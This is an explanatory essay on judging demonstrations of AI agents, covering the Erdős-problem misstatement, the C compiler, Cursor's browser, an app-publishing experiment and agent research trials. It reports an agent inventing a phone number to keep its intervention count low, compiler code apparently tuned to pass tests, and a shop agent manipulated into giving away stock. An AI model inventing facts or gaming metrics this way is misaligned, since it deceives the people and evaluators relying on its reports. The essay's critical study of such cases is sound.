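Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as solved or open. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so one may already have been published.

In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney posted that, after thousands of queries, GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". GPT-5 had found them in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, hadn't known about. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then shared the news but wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which made a successful literature search sound like ten new mathematical discoveries.

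Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The reposts left out what "open" meant on one website, which hardly anyone outside mathematics would have known. This claim was much easier to correct than the Devin video, because Bloom ran the list and anyone could look up the papers.

GPT-5 had found existing proofs, which was useful because an old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős, or state the result in terms that a modern mathematician wouldn't think to search for. But only inventing a proof, not finding one, would have been evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics.

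### When debunking goes too far

The correction removed ten pieces of evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems, but it didn't include any test in which GPT-5 tried to solve one and failed. So it didn't support the conclusion some people drew from the episode, that language models could only repeat mathematics that people had already done.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. For example, four points at the corners of a square with one-unit sides form four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two one-unit equilateral triangles that share a side form five. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the highest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than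 the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than he thought. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

Weil's post was still false, because a different model did the work seven months later. But the later result shows that the correction was little evidence about what AI would soon be able to do. After a post is debunked, readers should usually return to their earlier estimate of what AI can do. They might lower it slightly if the company had a strong reason to show a real success and apparently had none.

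Brown and Bloom showed that particular claims were wrong. Answer.AI instead recorded 14 failures, which are direct evidence of what Devin couldn't do, but only on those tasks and in the version available at the time. Quoting those failures now as a fact about AI agents would be generalising from a few runs, the same mistake that the launch video encouraged.

### How far corrections travel

The best-known study of how false claims spread, published in *Science* in 2018 by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be reposted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference was largest for political news. The study compared true stories with false ones, so it doesn't directly measure how many people who saw a false claim later saw the correction.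 It also predates AI agents, and an exaggerated caption on a real video may spread differently from an invented story.

Bareis argues that refuting hype only feeds it, because any engagement brings it more attention, and recommends ignoring the people who spread it or challenging their authority to speak. The study didn't test this advice. It may be sensible for vague prophecies about superintelligence, which nobody can check, but it would work badly for demonstrations. Brown and Bloom were persuasive because they dealt with the details. Someone who decided after October 2025 to ignore OpenAI's announcements about Erdős problems would also have ignored the proof in May.

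## What a well-documented demonstration can show

Someone who ignored every demonstration of an AI agent would miss good evidence. Kapoor and colleagues defend a more careful kind of demonstration, which they call an open-world evaluation. A team gives an agent a long, realistic task, usually only once or a few times, and then studies the full record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten such evaluations from 2025 and early 2026, and ran their own, in which an agent published an iPhone app.

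### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to tell an open-world evaluation from a benchmark.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live websites, services or customers |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
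| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close study of the agent's log |

An evaluation doesn't have to match the last column in every row. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include a project where agents wrote a compiler without internet access, because it was a single long task that the researcher studied in detail. A video of an agent booking a holiday shows a single task on a live website, but nobody can study the agent's work in detail without a log.

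### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train on similar tasks, and some platforms are used for both benchmarking and training. A model can also learn habits that only help with tests. For instance, always guessing raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but would be dangerous in a clinic. Many of the agents' solutions to SWE-bench programming problems pass the automatic tests even though the software's maintainers would reject them.

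Benchmarks can also understate ability, partly because of cost. Running a $20,000 task 300 times would cost $6 million, so benchmark designers choose shorter, cheaper tasks. A person can also solve a CAPTCHA for an agent during one long run, but can't do this for hundreds of tasks every time someone tests a new model.

The main argument for studying a single expensive run is that it can give early warning of abilities that may soon be common. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series. The early models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not handle any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Anyone who had studied the Opus 4.5 attempt would have been less surprised by the next one. But this is only one series, and some tasks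 that agents barely manage may stay difficult for years.

### The C compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote one for the programming language C. A simple loop gave each agent a new session whenever it finished the last. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code, which cost just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

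The summary by Kapoor and colleagues lists the human role as "monitoring", which seems to understate it. The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that kept them on course. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini, an expert, solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files GCC hadn't compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files.

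Carlini also published a list of defects:

- One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs very compact code. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so their compiler hands this stage to GCC.
- The agents' own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still unreliable. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- The compiled programs were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.
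- By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini could not get the agents past this.

The agents had used test suites to guide their work, so the 99% score shows that they reached their target, but it is weaker evidence of how the compiler would handle unfamiliar code. Chris Lattner, who built the rival C compiler Clang, found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests and concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond them (*The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). He still called the project a milestone and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

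### The Cursor browser

On January 14, 2026, the programming-tool company Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, in which its engineer Wilson Lin reported that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and written over a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work and divided it into tasks, which others carried out. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

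Two days later a programmer tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported checking the last 100 saved changes without finding a version that compiled cleanly, and suspected that the agents had never tried to compile their code. Cursor's post didn't explain how to run the browser or name a version that worked.

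That suspicion was probably wrong. In a longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that the team deliberately let agents save code with small errors, because requiring perfect code every time brought the whole system to a halt. Other agents usually fixed the errors soon after. At the system's peak rate of about 1,000 saved changes an hour, the 100 that the critic checked would cover only six minutes of work. But the complaint about the post was fair, since readers had no way to find a working version.

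Cursor then repaired the build and added instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a commentary with the same title as Lin's post. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he watched the browser load Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. The agents had also copied in ready-made code for jobs such as arranging items on a page, so "from scratch" was not quite accurate. Lin attributed this to the agents' instructions, which hadn't specified what they had to write themselves.

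Nobody outside Cursor knows how many tokens the browser took or how much it cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate 3 billion tokens and between $10,000 and $50,000. Lin mentions "trillions of tokens" in his first post, but that may include other projects. A screenshot in Willison's interview, from a later run, appears to show a single machine using about 13 billion tokens in under two days. Kapoor and colleagues' token estimate is therefore probably much too low.

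| | C compiler | Cursor browser |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Wrote the tests and found a way past the main obstacle | Wrote the instructions and redesigned the harness between runs |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published |
| Result | Compiled Linux and passed 99% of most test suites | Displayed real web pages |
| Main defects | Inefficient output, some reliance on GCC, fixes that broke other features | Slow, no working JavaScript, some borrowed code |

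### Why enthusiasts and critics disagreed

Kapoor and colleagues observe that the compiler looked impressive compared with what agents could do before and underwhelming compared with professional software. Reactions to the browser also depended on what people compared it with. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had recently predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought his prediction might be off by three years. The critic embedding-shapes judged the program by what the word "browser" implies, and asked only that it compile and open a simple page.

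Willison was judging the speed of progress and the critic was judging the quality of the product, so their judgements are compatible. Quality matters more for AGI, since most definitions compare a system with people. But GCC and Chrome are harsh comparisons, as large teams have worked on them for many years. A fairer comparison would be with what skilled programmers could build in two weeks or for $20,000. Neither project tested this, although Carlini thought doing the work himself would have cost far more.

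Lattner found nothing new in the compiler and believed that Claude had in effect translated large parts of existing compilers, whose code was in its training data. This would count heavily against Claude under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which gives little credit for solutions a system already contains. It would matter much less under a definition based on work, because programmers are also paid to adapt known designs.

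A critic of Cursor's browser soon produced better evidence than the original demonstration. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, spent three days directing a single agent and produced a small browser in 20,000 lines of code, without the outside libraries that Cursor's agents had used. This showed that AI could help to build a simple browser without hundreds of agents. The two projects are not a controlled comparison, because a person steered the single agent throughout and its browser was much smaller.

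### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues chose a task with easy programming but difficult paperwork. An agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which requires security certificates, a published privacy policy, several forms and a review by Apple. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the harness that many Moltbook agents used. The team gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts, and told it that this was a test. They had already spent about eight hours on the setup and done two practice runs that stopped before submission.

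The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, write and publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times:

- They restarted OpenClaw after it crashed.
- They gave the final approval for release, which Apple requires a person to do.
- Twice, they dealt with steps that Apple's security rules do not let software complete, such as approving a login.
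- They helped when the agent couldn't find login details it had been given earlier.

Only the last of these was the agent's fault. After someone prompted it, it found a stored key and used that instead of logging in.

In another mistake recorded in the log, the agent made up a contact phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Asking would have raised the count of interventions from five to six, so the agent did better on that measure by inventing the number. A count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of success unless someone also reads the log.

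The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on making and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied, which the harness prompted the agent to do every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to economise, the agent began passing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the App Store has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval is weak evidence of quality. Because the reviewers raised no substantive objections, the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

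The result is still a good warning about spam, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it. A spammer would have to do the setup only once, and at $25 each, a thousand submissions would cost about $25,000 plus occasional checking. Even if Apple rejected nine out of ten, a hundred would get through. The warning requires only that agents sometimes succeed, so one documented success is much stronger evidence for it than for a claim that agents can replace app developers.

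### Agents attempt open-ended research

Many of the same researchers then tried a harder kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's "personality" into traits and adjust each one separately. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data has changed.

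The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on running the model, with a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

This design avoids a problem with the usual test of AI-written research, which is to submit it to anonymous reviewers. A company can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted, much as a presenter can post only the successful runs. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

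The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one fault in the harness that the researchers fixed. They surveyed earlier work, repaired problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

- Poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak results as findings.
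- Little creativity when a design failed. A reviewing agent criticised the drafts again and again, but the authors of those drafts, also agents, mostly added caveats.
- Failure to start again. One agent tried a few ways to detect falling accuracy, then argued that no method of that kind could work, which the human reviewer called "proof by example".
- Poor use of time and money. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
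- Forgotten instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

To check whether the failures were specific to this model and harness, the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol used more realistic data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had most of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues are unusually open about their study's weaknesses. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly. However, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it before the experiment expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents did not, so the study also corrected a pessimistic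 view of their engineering. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, and its scores don't measure current models.

The compiler and browser projects took longer than the research agents' work and produced far more code, but the agents on those projects could check their progress. They could test whether the compiler built a program, and Lin chose a browser partly because its behaviour is well specified and anyone can see whether a page looks right. The research agents failed at deciding whether an idea was worth pursuing, which they had to judge for themselves.

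### Six questions for any demonstration

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run open-world evaluations. A reader can turn them into questions about any demonstration. The table does this for a post by Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, who wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that agents had built it in a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that the post had more than 6 million views.

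| Question | Answer for the browser |
|---|---|
| What ability is this meant to show, and what would follow from success? | Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents work together, and did not intend to make a usable browser. |
| When, why and how did people step in? | They didn't during the week-long run. Between runs, they changed the instructions and the harness. |
| Can outsiders study the log? | They can read the code and the history of changes to it. Lin describes detailed logs that the team analysed itself. |
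| Did anyone watch for mistakes during the run? | The team could observe the agents and stop the run, but could not steer it. |
| What happened in the practice runs? | Several earlier designs failed. In one, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. |
| What did it cost? | Cursor gave no price. |

In his post, Truell answered only the second question, and only for the final run. Most of the other answers came from Lin's two accounts and Willison's interview, which probably had far fewer readers.

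The answers support a more modest claim than the one many people took from the post. Once people had found a harness and instructions that worked, agents could spend a week writing a very large program without further direction, and the program could display real web pages. This was a notable achievement in January 2026. The headline of Goldman's article says the agents had "no human help", which is true only of the week they spent writing the program.

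Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system's ability to finish a long task by itself without losing track is a "very good indicator" of both its intelligence and its generality. The claim about intelligence is easier to defend. A week of coherent work requires planning and error correction, which are useful in many jobs. But all the work was programming, towards a goal that other people had specified in great detail. The agents in the research study also worked for days, and their persistence did not make up for poor judgement.

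### What a perfect record leaves unknown

Suppose the app experiment had involved no interventions, no invented phone number and no defects, and anyone could read the whole log. This would be much better evidence than a video, because readers could see how the agent dealt with each difficulty. An agent that finds a more efficient way to work without being told to has shown an ability that may help it with other tasks.

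Even so, a log only covers situations that came up. Apple never rejected the app, so a complete log still couldn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. Anthropic's experiment with a small shop is a clearer example. In its second phase, a Claude agent ran the business at a weekly profit, and accounts from an ordinary week would have looked like proof of competence. Then *Wall Street Journal* journalists set out to manipulate the agent and persuaded it to give away its stock.

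One run also can't show how often the agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that two attempts by the same agent may differ more than attempts by two different agents. A single run can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's either. That would require repeating the task with only one of them changed, but Kirgis and colleagues changed both in their second test.

The biggest gap is in evidence of generality. A perfect record of an agent publishing an app doesn't show whether it can teach a class, settle a dispute between colleagues or choose a research question. Filling this gap would take records of many different tasks, preferably chosen by people who didn't know which ones the agent could do, rather than more detail about the same run. Kapoor and colleagues plan further experiments in AI research, governance, complex software and physical work, but even a dozen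 successes across these fields would leave much of human work untested.
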